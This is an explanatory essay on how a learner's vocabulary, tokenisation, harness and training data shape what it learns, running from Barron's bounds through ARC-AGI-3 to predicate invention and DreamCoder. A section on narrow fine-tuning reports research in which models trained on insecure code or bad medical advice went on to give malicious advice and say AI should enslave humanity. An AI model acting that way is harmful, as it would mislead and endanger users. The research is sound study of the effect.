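Barron measured how much a function oscillates by splitting it into waves and adding up each wave's strength times its frequency. If this total, $C_f$, is finite, then for every *n* some network with *n* hidden units approximates the function with an average squared error of at most $(2rC_f)^2/n$ on cases within a distance *r* of the origin. If the network is replaced by a weighted sum of *n* functions fixed in advance, the worst-case error over all functions with the same limit on $C_f$ is at least of order $(1/n)^{2/d}$, where *d* is the number of inputs.

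With ten inputs, the exponent 2/*d* is only 1/5. The table shows how many more terms it then takes to reduce the squared error at these two rates.

| Squared error falls to | Adjustable units | Fixed functions, at best |
|---|---|---|
| one half | 2 times as many | 32 times as many |
| one tenth | 10 times as many | 100,000 times as many |
| one hundredth | 100 times as many | 10 billion times as many |

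Fixed functions do badly because a function of many inputs can vary in many ways. Barron's proof uses waves that complete a whole number of cycles along each input. Counting the flat wave, there are six waves with at most five cycles in total when there is one input, and 3,003 when there are ten. The waves are orthogonal, so combining some of them doesn't help to approximate another. Barron shows that *n* fixed functions cannot come close to every one of 2*n* orthogonal functions. When *n* is 1, for example, a single line has to approximate two perpendicular directions, and even the best line, the diagonal, is 45 degrees from each. Training can instead turn an adjustable unit towards whichever waves the function contains.

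The 1/*n* rate arises the same way as the accuracy of an opinion poll. The function can be written as an average over infinitely many possible units. A random sample of *n* units has an expected squared error proportional to 1/*n*, so at least one set of *n* units must do that well.

This is a strong argument for learned features, but it has important conditions. $C_f$ can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, although Barron lists many functions for which it grows slowly. He proved that good weights exist, but knew of no training method guaranteed to find them in a reasonable time. Estimating the weights from *N* examples adds an error of the order of (*nd*/*N*) log *N*, so extra units eventually increase the total error unless the number of examples grows too. The bound covers only cases within the distance *r*, so it does not contradict the failure of ReLU networks to continue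 *x*² beyond their training range.

Adjustable units also start from the same *d* inputs as fixed functions, so they cannot make up for a relevant quantity that nobody measured.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), drew a similar conclusion from 70 years of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argues that researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and general methods that used far more computation overtook those programs.

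The computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical programs beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges or for solids called generalised cylinders. Modern networks do not need anyone to define these features.

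Sutton concludes that designers should build in only methods of search and learning. He thinks the system should discover even simple ideas about space, objects and symmetry for itself.

His examples are good evidence that hand-written features tend to be outperformed when computation is plentiful, but weaker evidence that the designer's vocabulary stops mattering. In chess and Go, the position of the pieces and a few facts about earlier moves describe a case completely, and the rules determine who has won. No relevant feature can be missing from that description, which is rarely true of a medical record or a loan application.

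Sutton also mentions that vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances. Convolution applies the same small detector everywhere in a picture, so a network that learns to recognise an ear in one corner can recognise it in another. This works well for holiday photographs but less well for printed forms, where the meaning of a tick depends on which box it is in.

Sutton is unsure whether language models fit his lesson. In a September 2025 interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, quoted in lecture slides by Rogers (2026), he said that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". That knowledge is the training text, which people wrote in terms they found useful. The podcast's host takes Sutton's main complaint to be that language models cannot learn on the job.

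### What the designer still chooses

Designers of learned systems still choose the sensors, input format, architecture, training data and possible outputs, as well as the tokens if the input is text. The choice of architecture can matter a lot. A built-in minimum operation let the shortest-path networks handle larger graphs.

Outputs are easy to overlook because they seem to belong to the task. An image classifier usually has one output for each label on a fixed list. It computes a score $z_i$ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

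$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network's output probabilities always add up to 1. If the only labels are "cat" and "dog", the network must divide the whole probability between them, even when the picture shows a fox. If the score for "dog" is 2 higher than the score for "cat", the network gives "dog" a probability of 88%. That figure only compares "dog" with "cat" and doesn't estimate whether the animal is either.

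More layers or more pictures of cats and dogs would not change this. A designer could make the program give no answer when the highest probability is low, but a picture of a fox may well produce a high one. Adding a third label, "other", would require training examples of other things, which somebody has to choose. The hidden features may separate foxes from dogs, but the network has no output for that distinction.

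A language model is less restricted because it can combine its fixed list of tokens into any text, including the name of an animal that has no token of its own. The restriction returns when a developer asks the model to choose from a set of labels, such as "complaint" or "enquiry" for each customer's message.

### How tokens divide words and numbers

Most language models receive text as tokens from a list that a separate program compiled before training. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Suppose the text contains "the" six times, "then" twice and "hen" once. The most frequent pair is *h* and *e*, which occurs nine times, so "he" becomes a token. The most frequent pair is now *t* and "he", which occurs eight times, so "the" becomes a token too. If the program stops there, it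 splits "then" into "the" and "n", and "hen" into "he" and "n". The two words share only the token "n", even though "then" contains "hen".

The network receives an arbitrary number for each token, which doesn't indicate how the token is spelled. If a tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the network can count the *r*s only if it has learned that the first token contains one and the second contains two. It has to learn such facts separately for each token, and there may be 100,000 tokens. If each letter were a token, a single counting rule would work for every word.

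The vocabulary is adequate in both cases, because words with different spellings have different descriptions. Tokenisation affects which rules are easy to learn, as the choice between "green" and "grue" did for the learner that preferred rules with few features.

Numbers raise a similar problem. Some tokenisers split them from the left into groups of up to three digits, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45, and 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token 123 stands for 12,300 in the first number and 1,230,000 in the second. Adding 1 to 999999 turns 999 and 999 into 100, 000 and 0, which shifts every boundary. If the groups start from the right, the last token always covers the hundreds, tens and units, and the sum becomes 1, 000 and 000. Longer tokens also give the network more to learn, since there are 100 pairs of single digits but a million pairs of three-digit groups.

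Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse tested this in 2024 by adding commas to the numbers they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that the digits were grouped from the right. The models solved the same addition problems much more accurately with the commas. The gap was smaller for more capable models, which suggests that a network can partly learn to compensate for an awkward split. Lukas Edman and colleagues found a similar problem with letters that year. Most of the models they tested could spell out their tokens but often failed to insert, delete or swap letters.

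A model that reasons in writing can avoid much of the trouble by spelling a word one letter at a time before counting its letters. The split may still matter even when such a model answers correctly, because the model may have taken extra steps to undo it.

One alternative is to drop the token list and give the network bytes, the units in which computers store text. There are only 256 possible bytes, and most English characters take one each, but the resulting sequences are longer. If a typical token covers four characters, a text has four times as many bytes as tokens, and a transformer that compares every position with every other makes 16 times as many comparisons.

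Learned segmentation reduces this computation. In the Byte Latent Transformer, which Artidoro Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta described in 2024, a small network estimates how hard each byte is to predict and starts a new group at the hard ones. A larger network then processes whole groups, so predictable stretches, such as the end of a long word, need little computation. In their tests, the design matched a token-based model trained with a similar amount of computation and handled spelling better. Later designs learn the boundaries by gradient descent along with the rest of the model. The bytes themselves still follow a human standard, which stores an English letter in one byte and most Chinese characters in three.

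### ARC puzzles, from hand-written operations to invented notation

François Chollet introduced the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system handles tasks unlike those it has seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, in which a rule, such as keeping only the largest shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Since every puzzle has its own rule, ARC is a good test of whether a system's vocabulary covers situations its designer did not foresee.

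Early solvers depended on hand-written operations. Johan Sokrates Wind won a competition in 2020 with a program that searched for combinations of grid operations he had written himself. The program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. A program of this kind cannot solve a puzzle about the number of holes in a shape if it has no operation for finding holes and nothing to build one from. Adding operations makes the search longer. Going from 100 operations to 200 raises the number of four-operation sequences from 100 million to 1.6 billion.

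Language models made it possible to drop the designer's list. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the example pairs. This solved about half of a public set. Jeremy Berman later replaced the programs with plain English instructions. A model wrote, carried out and revised them, and this method reached about 80% on the first version of ARC.

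Python can express any rule that a computer can carry out, including the right one. But countless wrong programs also fit the two or three example pairs, just as they would for Mitchell's unrestricted learner. The search works because a model trained on human code tends to propose programs that people would find sensible, such as one that looks for symmetry. This bias now comes from the training data instead of being built in by hand by the designer.

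A model may do much worse when the designer imposes an unfamiliar language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on the same 80 programming problems in ordinary languages and in five esoteric ones, which are deliberately awkward to use. Brainfuck, for example, has just eight commands for working on a tape of numbers. Any program can be written in each of these esoteric languages. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but the best result in an esoteric language was nine problems (11.2%), even though the prompt included the language's documentation and the model could correct its program after seeing how it ran.

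Without such feedback, the models solved only problems from the easiest of four levels, such as adding two integers. Three worked examples raised the average score by just 0.8 percentage points. Sharma and Chopra attribute the poor results mostly to unfamiliarity, since public collections of Python code outnumber those in the esoteric languages by a factor of 340 to more than 60,000. Their figures only partly support this, because the models sometimes did better in the language with fewer collections. They did better in Befunge-98 (86 collections) than in Brainfuck (2,028), and better in Shakespeare (11) than in Whitespace (125). The languages' awkward primitives probably matter too. The models tested, including GPT-5.4, are older than the one that set the recent ARC records.

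The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces static puzzles with small games. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes this as a change from passive reasoning to adapting on the fly. The player gets no instructions and must learn the controls and the goal by experiment. A language model plays through a harness, software that gives it each frame of the game as text and sends its moves back.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history when it no longer fits. The table's "effort" setting controls how much the model reasons before each move.

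| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept Sol's reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it. The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI says its tokeniser turns each character of these grids into one token, so awkward splitting probably did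 not cause the low score.

A harness determines part of the description of each case. Two frames that look identical can need different moves, depending on what the player has already discovered about a button. If the model's input omits that discovery, the description isn't enough to choose the move. ARC Prize maintains that the Standard harness provides everything needed to solve the games and leaves the model responsible for keeping good notes. That is a fair test of note-taking, but the score also depends on a decision about memory made outside the model. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

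Both additions to the harness are general ways of managing a long conversation, so the gap does not show that OpenAI put knowledge of the games into it. The adapter has both additions, so the gap does not show which of them helped. The gap is also a poor measure of progress over time. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement in the model.

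Astra also provides the best evidence that a learned system can go beyond the terms it was given. It developed a shorthand for each game. In one note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" records a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Another maps operations such as "rotate" to the coordinates of the controls that perform them. When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test, it wrote its own software for a maze game. It started with a route finder, then added combat rules and a model of moving patrols, though nobody had given it a primitive for "patrol". It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

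In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems only recombine what their designers foresaw. But the games are a favourable setting, because they have fixed rules and definite goals, and each frame arrives as a complete grid of symbols. ARC Prize says that the games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

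### Varied training data and the rule a network learns

A vocabulary that a network learns for itself still influences how it generalises, and that vocabulary depends on the training data. Li and Webb (2026) studied this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small transformers on a simple pattern task. Each input gives three tokens as an example, then two more tokens, and the network has to add a third that completes the same pattern. If the tokens were words, the answer to "cup hat cup, pen key" would be "pen" (pattern ABA), and the answer to "cup hat hat, pen key" would be "key" (pattern ABB).

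A network can solve this by comparing the third word with the first two, which works for any words, or by relying on statistics about particular words. To find out which it did, Li and Webb recorded the network's internal values at the third word and averaged them separately for ABA and ABB examples made from the same words. In new examples, they subtracted one average and added the other. If the network represents the pattern separately from the words, this should switch its answer to the one required by the opposite pattern. Their "flip rate" is the share of cases in which the answer switched this way.

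They trained the networks in the table on two million different prompts each and measured the flip rate when accuracy first reached 95%.

| Different tokens in training | Number of rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

All these networks answered new prompts of the familiar kind well, so a developer could not tell from the test scores that those trained on few tokens and rules had a different solution. When Li and Webb kept training the networks with 50 or 100 tokens long after their accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate rose sharply. A developer who stopped training at 95% accuracy would have kept the statistical solution.

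In another experiment, Li and Webb made the shortcut explicit by giving every token a fixed role. For example, "cup" and "pen" might appear only as A, and "hat" and "key" only as B. The third word alone is then enough to identify the pattern. If it is an A word, the network can copy the fourth word, and otherwise the fifth, without comparing any words. With these fixed roles, accuracy on similar prompts stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero.

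The next test swapped the roles. In "hat cup hat, key pen" the correct answer is "key", but a network using the shortcut copies "pen" because the third word is a B word. Networks trained on 100 tokens with fixed roles failed this test, while those with larger vocabularies passed, perhaps because learning the roles of thousands of tokens is harder than learning to compare two. The test cannot rule out every shortcut, because a network that picks whichever of the last two words belongs to the same class as the third would also answer "key".

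In these experiments, the designer's influence came from choosing the examples. Every network could distinguish all its tokens and represent the general rule in its weights. The variety of the examples determined whether training produced a feature for the pattern or a collection of facts about words.

Li and Webb go further and conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause. They removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for abstract rules, and flip rates stayed at about 90% or higher. Even a plain network without attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions, reached 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps. Results were similar on a second task, in which the network had to learn to answer "tall" when given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob".

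This conclusion holds for the tasks Li and Webb tested, but their results don't justify extending it to longer inputs. Their main comparison always used five tokens in the same positions, so a plain network could learn which positions to compare. When Delétang and colleagues tested longer sequences, more data did not make up for the lack of a suitable kind of memory. Li and Webb acknowledge that their small networks reproduced only part of the mechanism found in large language models, and that training on mixed data may go differently at the scale of those models.

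### Narrow examples with broad effects

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The model already has a large vocabulary of features by then, which can lead it to apply a narrow lesson to unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a coding request was answered with insecure code and no mention of the security holes. When they asked the model about subjects other than coding, it sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humanity. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

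The examples fit both "write insecure code" and "behave harmfully". A person who knew the purpose of the training might think the narrow rule was the obvious one. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why training so readily produces the broad one, using models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They could train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but only by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model misbehaved more generally. The general solution fitted the examples better for a given amount of change to the model, and small disturbances to the weights damaged it less.

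A likely explanation is that the original model already had features for harmful or malicious behaviour in general, learned from the varied human writing in its training data. Strengthening those features takes one simple change, while being harmful about medicine and helpful about everything else also requires an exception. The broad rule is therefore shorter in the model's own vocabulary, which the people who chose the medical examples did not specify and may not have known.

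## Can a learner add the terms it lacks?

The features that a network forms during training are hard to identify, let alone name. In a program with an explicit vocabulary, one can see when a new term is added and check which answers it changes.

The integration program Utgoff and Mitchell designed has no description that covers cos⁵*x* and cos⁷*x* but not cos⁶*x*. It could add one by combining existing terms, but "5 or 7" would leave out cos⁹*x*, and "any integer except 6" would wrongly include cos⁸*x*.

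### Working backwards to "odd integer"

Utgoff and Mitchell's better repair starts from why the method worked. The program already counts the integral of a polynomial as solvable. It takes the successful solution for cos⁷*x*, which ends in such an integral, and works backwards through the five steps, finding which expressions each step would have turned into something solvable.

| Step, last one first | What the step does | Expressions that lead to a solution |
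|---|---|---|
| 5 | multiplies out a polynomial raised to an integer power *k* | $\int (\text{polynomial in } u)^k\,du$ |
| 4 | substitutes *u* for *f*(*x*) when *f*′(*x*) is a factor | $\int (\text{polynomial in } f(x))^k f'(x)\,dx$ |
| 3 | replaces cos²*x* with 1 − sin²*x* | $\int (\cos^2x)^k\cos x\,dx$ |
| 2 | rewrites *f*ʳ as (*f*²) to the power *r*/2 | $\int \cos^r x\,\cos x\,dx$, where *r*/2 is an integer |
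| 1 | splits one factor off a power *c* | $\int \cos^c x\,dx$, where (*c* − 1)/2 is an integer |

In the row for step 3, the polynomial is 1 − *u*² and *f*(*x*) is sin *x*, whose derivative is cos *x*. The last row requires a real number *c* for which (*c* − 1)/2 is an integer, so *c* must be odd. The language has no term for odd integers, so the program adds one. The new term covers the ninth power, because (9 − 1)/2 is 4, but not the eighth, because (8 − 1)/2 is 3.5. The program derived the term from only one solved problem and had not encountered either power.

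The new term can be no more accurate than the definitions of the steps. The condition, as Utgoff and Mitchell print it, also admits *c* = −1, which gives 1/cos *x*. The bracket is then raised to the power −1 and does not multiply out to a polynomial. If the definition of step 5 restricts *k* to non-negative integers, that restriction carries back to *c* and excludes this case, but if the definition only says "integer", the new term wrongly includes it.

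When both kinds of repair are available, the program chooses "odd integer" over "5 or 7", because the derivation gives a sufficient condition for success and covers more cases. It must then find the term's place in the hierarchy. The definition clearly implies that odd integers are real numbers, but showing that they are integers takes some arithmetic. If the program places "odd integer" beside "integer" instead of under it, the term is still correctly defined and usable.

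Utgoff and Mitchell worked through this example by hand. Utgoff's *Adjusting Bias in Concept Learning* (1983) reported on an implementation of the approach, and his *Shift of Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (1986) gave a fuller account of his program STABB ("Shift To A Better Bias"). STABB extended the language of LEX, a program that learned when to apply methods of integration. One of STABB's procedures added the narrowest combination of existing terms that fitted the examples. Another worked backwards through solutions and derived "odd integer" automatically.

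STABB could do this because someone had given it the integration steps in a form it could run backwards, a definition of a solved problem, and enough algebra to combine the conditions. A spam filter or a program that learns from medical records has no solution steps to go back through. Even for integration, Utgoff and Mitchell thought the analysis too difficult to replace learning from examples. They also expected many of the proposed terms to be wrong, so they wanted a program to add terms provisionally and withdraw those that did not work.

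Grosof and Russell (1990), in *Shift of Bias As Non-Monotonic Reasoning*, suggested a general way to organise such changes. The learner assumes by default that the right rule is in the small language, and falls back on a weaker assumption if the examples contradict this. This makes the shift of bias a matter of logic, but someone still has to supply the defaults and rank them, and they left open what would justify a ranking. They quote a 1985 paper by Alan Bundy and colleagues that described automatic changes to the description language as "the most urgent problem facing automatic learning".

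### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat had already written a program, AM, that coined terms without being given a target concept. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes how AM started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, such as union, and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for what to investigate next. In one hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also arrived at the theorem that every whole number greater than 1 has a unique factorisation into primes.

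AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by changing the code. For example, its definition of equality made two lists equal if both were empty, or if their first items were equal and the remaining lists were equal. Deleting the comparison of first items makes the definition cover any two lists of the same length. Haase, who reimplemented part of AM, explains in *Discovery Systems* (1987) how AM got from this new definition to numbers. A heuristic named CANONIZE looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length equal, and found one by replacing every item with the letter T. A list of three Ts can then stand for the number 3, and joining two such lists adds their numbers.

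AM built further concepts from these. It found that some numbers' factorisations were pairs and formed the concept of a prime number. It then restricted addition to primes and found that the results were the even numbers, which led it to Goldbach's conjecture. It also produced many useless concepts, such as an operation that tests whether two things are equal and inserts the answer, true or false, into a set.

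AM eventually stopped producing good ideas. Lenat and Brown argue in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this happened because AM kept opening up new fields but could not discover heuristics suited to them. Lenat first tried to fix this by making heuristics another field for the program to explore, which turned out to be much harder than he had expected.

Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, attributes the difficulty to the close relationship between Lisp and mathematics. Small changes to the Lisp code for a useful mathematical concept often produced another useful concept, but such changes to the code for a useful heuristic almost always produced one that was useless or worse. AM's success therefore owed much to its notation.

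In Eurisko, AM's successor, Lenat used a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, rather than writing it as a single block of Lisp. Changing one slot therefore usually produced a meaningful variant. He reports new concepts, designs and heuristics from work in eight fields, including the design of naval fleets for a game and of three-dimensional computer chips. But the notation fitted its subject again partly because Lenat had redesigned it himself. Eurisko could also modify its own control code, but this always led to bugs, which Lenat attributed partly to its limited programming ability.

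Haase also attributes AM's decline to its limited ability to build on its own results. A program with a hundred concepts and a way of combining any two can produce at most 10,000 new ones in one round. If it can combine those too, the next round offers about a hundred million, but otherwise it soon runs out. CANONIZE recognised only a few ways of changing a list, such as reordering or replacing items, and the lists of Ts that it produced had no structure for it to work on. AM used it only once, for the step to numbers. Haase's own program, Cyrano, represented "five" as the class of all five-item lists so that it could find patterns among such classes, but as of 1987 it had not yet done so.

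Much of this depends on the account of Lenat, who built both programs. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, and cited it as an example of research that others could not build on. Lenat agreed with their call for better reporting, though he wished they had picked another program. Haase's reconstruction partly answers the complaint, because it identifies a particular mechanism and shows why it stopped. It also gives the critics some support, because the program had made lists of Ts, and Lenat connected them with the general idea of a number when he named them "Numbers".

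### Inventing predicates

Inductive logic programming (ILP) defines vocabulary extension more precisely, as predicate invention. An ILP system receives positive and negative examples and background knowledge, which consists of facts and rules written in logic, and searches for further rules that explain the examples. It invents a predicate when the rules it finds contain one that appears in neither the examples nor the background knowledge.

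*Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) gives a standard example. A system knows who is whose mother and who is whose father, and has to learn "grandparent". It can do so with a predicate of its own, labelled "inv":

```
inv(A, B)          ←  mother(A, B)
inv(A, B)          ←  father(A, B)
grandparent(A, B)  ←  inv(A, C), inv(C, B)
```

The invented predicate means "parent". Without it, the system needs four rules, one each for a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (2021) measures a program's size by its number of literals, which are single statements such as mother(A, B). The program above has seven literals, and the four rules have twelve. For ancestors ten generations back, the invented predicate reduces the number of literals from 11,264 to 15.

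The saving also affects predictions. Suppose that the examples include every kind of grandparent except a father's father, and that the negative examples rule out anything looser than the true rule. Three separate rules would take nine literals, so a learner that prefers the shortest program invents "parent" instead, and its program also correctly covers fathers' fathers. If the examples had included only two kinds of grandparent, two separate rules with six literals would have been shorter, and the learner would not have invented "parent".

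*Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* separates necessary invention, where the task can't be solved without a new predicate, from useful invention, where a new predicate makes the solution shorter. "Parent" is useful but not necessary, because replacing "inv" with its two definitions recovers the four original rules. The same substitution works whenever no definition refers to itself. If a language bans such self-reference but doesn't limit the number or length of its rules, an invented predicate can only abbreviate what the language could already state.

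Stahl (1995), in *The Appropriateness of Predicate Invention as Bias Shift Operation in ILP*, proved that for some restricted languages predicate invention does not help when learning has failed. She also characterised the languages for which it does. This distinction matters because a learner can spend a lot of time searching for new predicates in a language where the search cannot succeed.

A learner may have to invent a term when the term's definition refers to itself. Quicksort, for example, picks an item, splits the rest of the list into smaller and larger items, sorts both parts and joins them. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) observes that a system would need to invent predicates for splitting and joining lists if its background knowledge lacked them. Each predicate is defined by applying it again to the rest of the list, so no finite number of substitutions could eliminate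 it for lists of every length.

Researchers have wanted predicate invention since ILP began in the late 1980s, but for a long time it worked badly. *Turning 30* (2020) calls the early attempts unsuccessful and lists several popular systems that left the feature out. According to *Theory reconstruction* (2016), methods that looked for commonalities or differences between formulas tended to produce too many predicates, many of them useless. The search is also poorly constrained. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021) explains that when nobody has described a predicate, the system has to decide even how many arguments it takes and in what order.

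Metagol, the system that revived interest in the 2010s, reduces these choices with templates. In one template, a predicate *P* holds between A and B if *Q* holds between A and C and *R* holds between C and B. "Grandparent" fits this template, with "inv" as both *Q* and *R*. The template fixes the number and order of the arguments, but a person normally has to supply the template. In a harder task, a later version of Metagol had to turn a list such as [alice, bob, charlie] into [alic, bo]. It invented a predicate that drops the last item, then used it both on each word and on the list of words.

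POPPI, the system in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, does not use such templates. It extends POPPER, which proposes a logic program, tests it on the examples and turns each failure into a constraint on later proposals. For instance, if a program covers a negative example, every more general program will cover it too, so POPPER can skip them all. POPPI allows the proposed programs to contain new predicates and uses a general-purpose constraint solver to search for them. In tests, inventing predicates greatly improved learning when it was useful and did little harm when it was not. The user still has to supply background knowledge from which a solution can be built.

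### Libraries of reusable functions

A long program can be practically impossible to find even when the language can express it. Take a language with 20 operations and a task that needs a sequence of twelve, which gives 20¹², or about four million billion, possible sequences. Suppose the learner has already solved easier tasks and named three useful sequences of four operations each. If the new task needs those three in some order, the solution is now three terms long in a language with 23 terms, so there are 23³, or 12,167, candidates. At a million programs a second, the original search takes about 130 years and the new one about a hundredth of a second.

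Kevin Ellis and colleagues built DreamCoder, presented in 2021, around this saving. It repeats three steps. First, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. Next, it looks for pieces that the solutions share, rewriting the solutions in equivalent forms if necessary, and adds a piece to its library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. Finally, it trains a neural network to predict from a task's examples which library functions the solution will use. The training data are solved tasks and programs that DreamCoder assembles at random from the library.

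DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. The best competitor had solved 82.4% with more computing time. In another test, DreamCoder learned a library of list functions and used it to write a short sorting program. Written out in the original operations, that program makes 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that brute-force search would have taken more than 10⁷² years to find it. In a test on 60 formulas from physics and mathematics revision sheets, DreamCoder first built functions for handling vectors, then a general pattern for inverse-square laws, and eventually found programs for 93% of the formulas.

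DreamCoder also meets Haase's requirement, because its library functions are ordinary programs that the next round can build on. When Ellis and colleagues reduced its starting vocabulary to a handful of operations from 1959 Lisp, it rebuilt standard tools for processing lists, though this took about five days on 64 processors for 20 tasks. People had chosen those tasks, and DreamCoder expands its library only by compressing solutions it can find with its current vocabulary, so it can't start if every task is too hard. Language models can now write most such programs directly, but they also benefit from naming the solutions they find.

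### Terms that language models propose

A language model can suggest terms that a search program working from the examples and the existing vocabulary would not try. A separate check then has to reject the bad ones.

Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues used this arrangement for a web-browsing agent in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025). The agent starts with primitive actions such as clicking and typing. After each attempt at a task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If so, a model turns parts of the recorded actions into functions, such as "search for a product", and rewrites the solution to use them. The agent then runs the rewritten solution on the website. A function joins the agent's list of actions only if the rerun completes the task and uses the new functions, and every call to them changes something on the page.

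On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites, the new functions raised the success rate from 32.7% to 40.4%. An agent that stored the same kind of experience as written advice reached 36.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the check. The functions also cut the number of steps by 10.7 to 15.3%. When the agent moved to a different website, some functions still worked and others needed revision.

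These experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which later models have long overtaken, so the absolute scores mean little now and the comparison between the versions is more informative. Another language model checks whether the task succeeded, and if it is wrong, a faulty function can enter the vocabulary. The rerun also repeats the task the function came from, so it shows that the function reproduces a known solution but doesn't test whether it will suit the next task.

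LaSR, by Arya Grayeli and colleagues (2024), adds a library of concepts to the symbolic regression program PySR. A language model describes in words what the best formulas so far have in common, then uses these descriptions to suggest new formulas. LaSR recovered 72 of 100 physics equations, compared with 59 for PySR alone. Many of those equations were probably in the language model's training data, so the score may partly reflect memory. LaSR tests the formulas against data but does not test the concepts directly. It keeps a concept if that concept continues to lead to good formulas.

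In VisualPredicator, by Yichao Liang and colleagues (2025), the terms are predicates for a robot's planner. A model that accepts both images and text writes each predicate as a short Python function, which can read the positions of objects or send the model a yes-or-no question about a camera image. From these proposals, the system keeps a small set that explains its record of which actions succeeded and which failed. In one simulated task, a machine works only when both sides of a balance hold the same number of blocks. The planner's original vocabulary cannot express this condition, so the planner cannot plan to bring it about until the system adds a predicate for it.

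Checking a proposed term against examples has the same weakness as any other inference from them. Suppose a language model is given the cosine exercises with the powers 5, 7 and 6 and proposes "prime number" as the missing term. The term fits, since 5 and 7 are prime and 6 is not. Adding cos³*x* and cos¹¹*x* as positive examples and cos⁴*x* as a negative one would not expose the mistake either. Distinguishing "prime number" from "odd number" requires a power that fits only one of them, such as 9 or 2. STABB's derivation did not have this problem because it used the reasons for success. A language model that can do calculus could follow the same derivation, which, where possible, is a much stronger check than a handful of examples.

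Language models can also name predicates that other programs invent. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* has them suggest names based on the rules in which the predicates appear, because a predicate called "inv" is hard to understand and therefore hard to reuse. This is useful, but a name that seems good can be broader than the predicate's definition. If a system had learned "inv" only from examples of mothers, "parent" might seem like a good name, and people would not expect the rule to fail on fathers.

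### New terms from old ones

One can object that none of these systems really goes beyond its original vocabulary. "Odd integer" is built from subtraction, halving and a test for integers. "Parent" is short for "mother or father", and any function DreamCoder invents expands into the operations that Ellis and colleagues supplied. If the original language is as powerful as Python, an invented term adds nothing to the hypothesis space.

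That is correct, but it doesn't address which rules a learner can find. The sorting program was expressible before DreamCoder learned anything, but finding it then would have taken 10⁷² years. For a user with limited time, a rule that no search will reach is effectively inexpressible. In weaker languages, a new term can even enlarge the hypothesis space. Utgoff and Mitchell's program could do the arithmetic behind "odd integer" when it analysed solutions, but its language for stating rules could not use that arithmetic until a person or STABB added the term.

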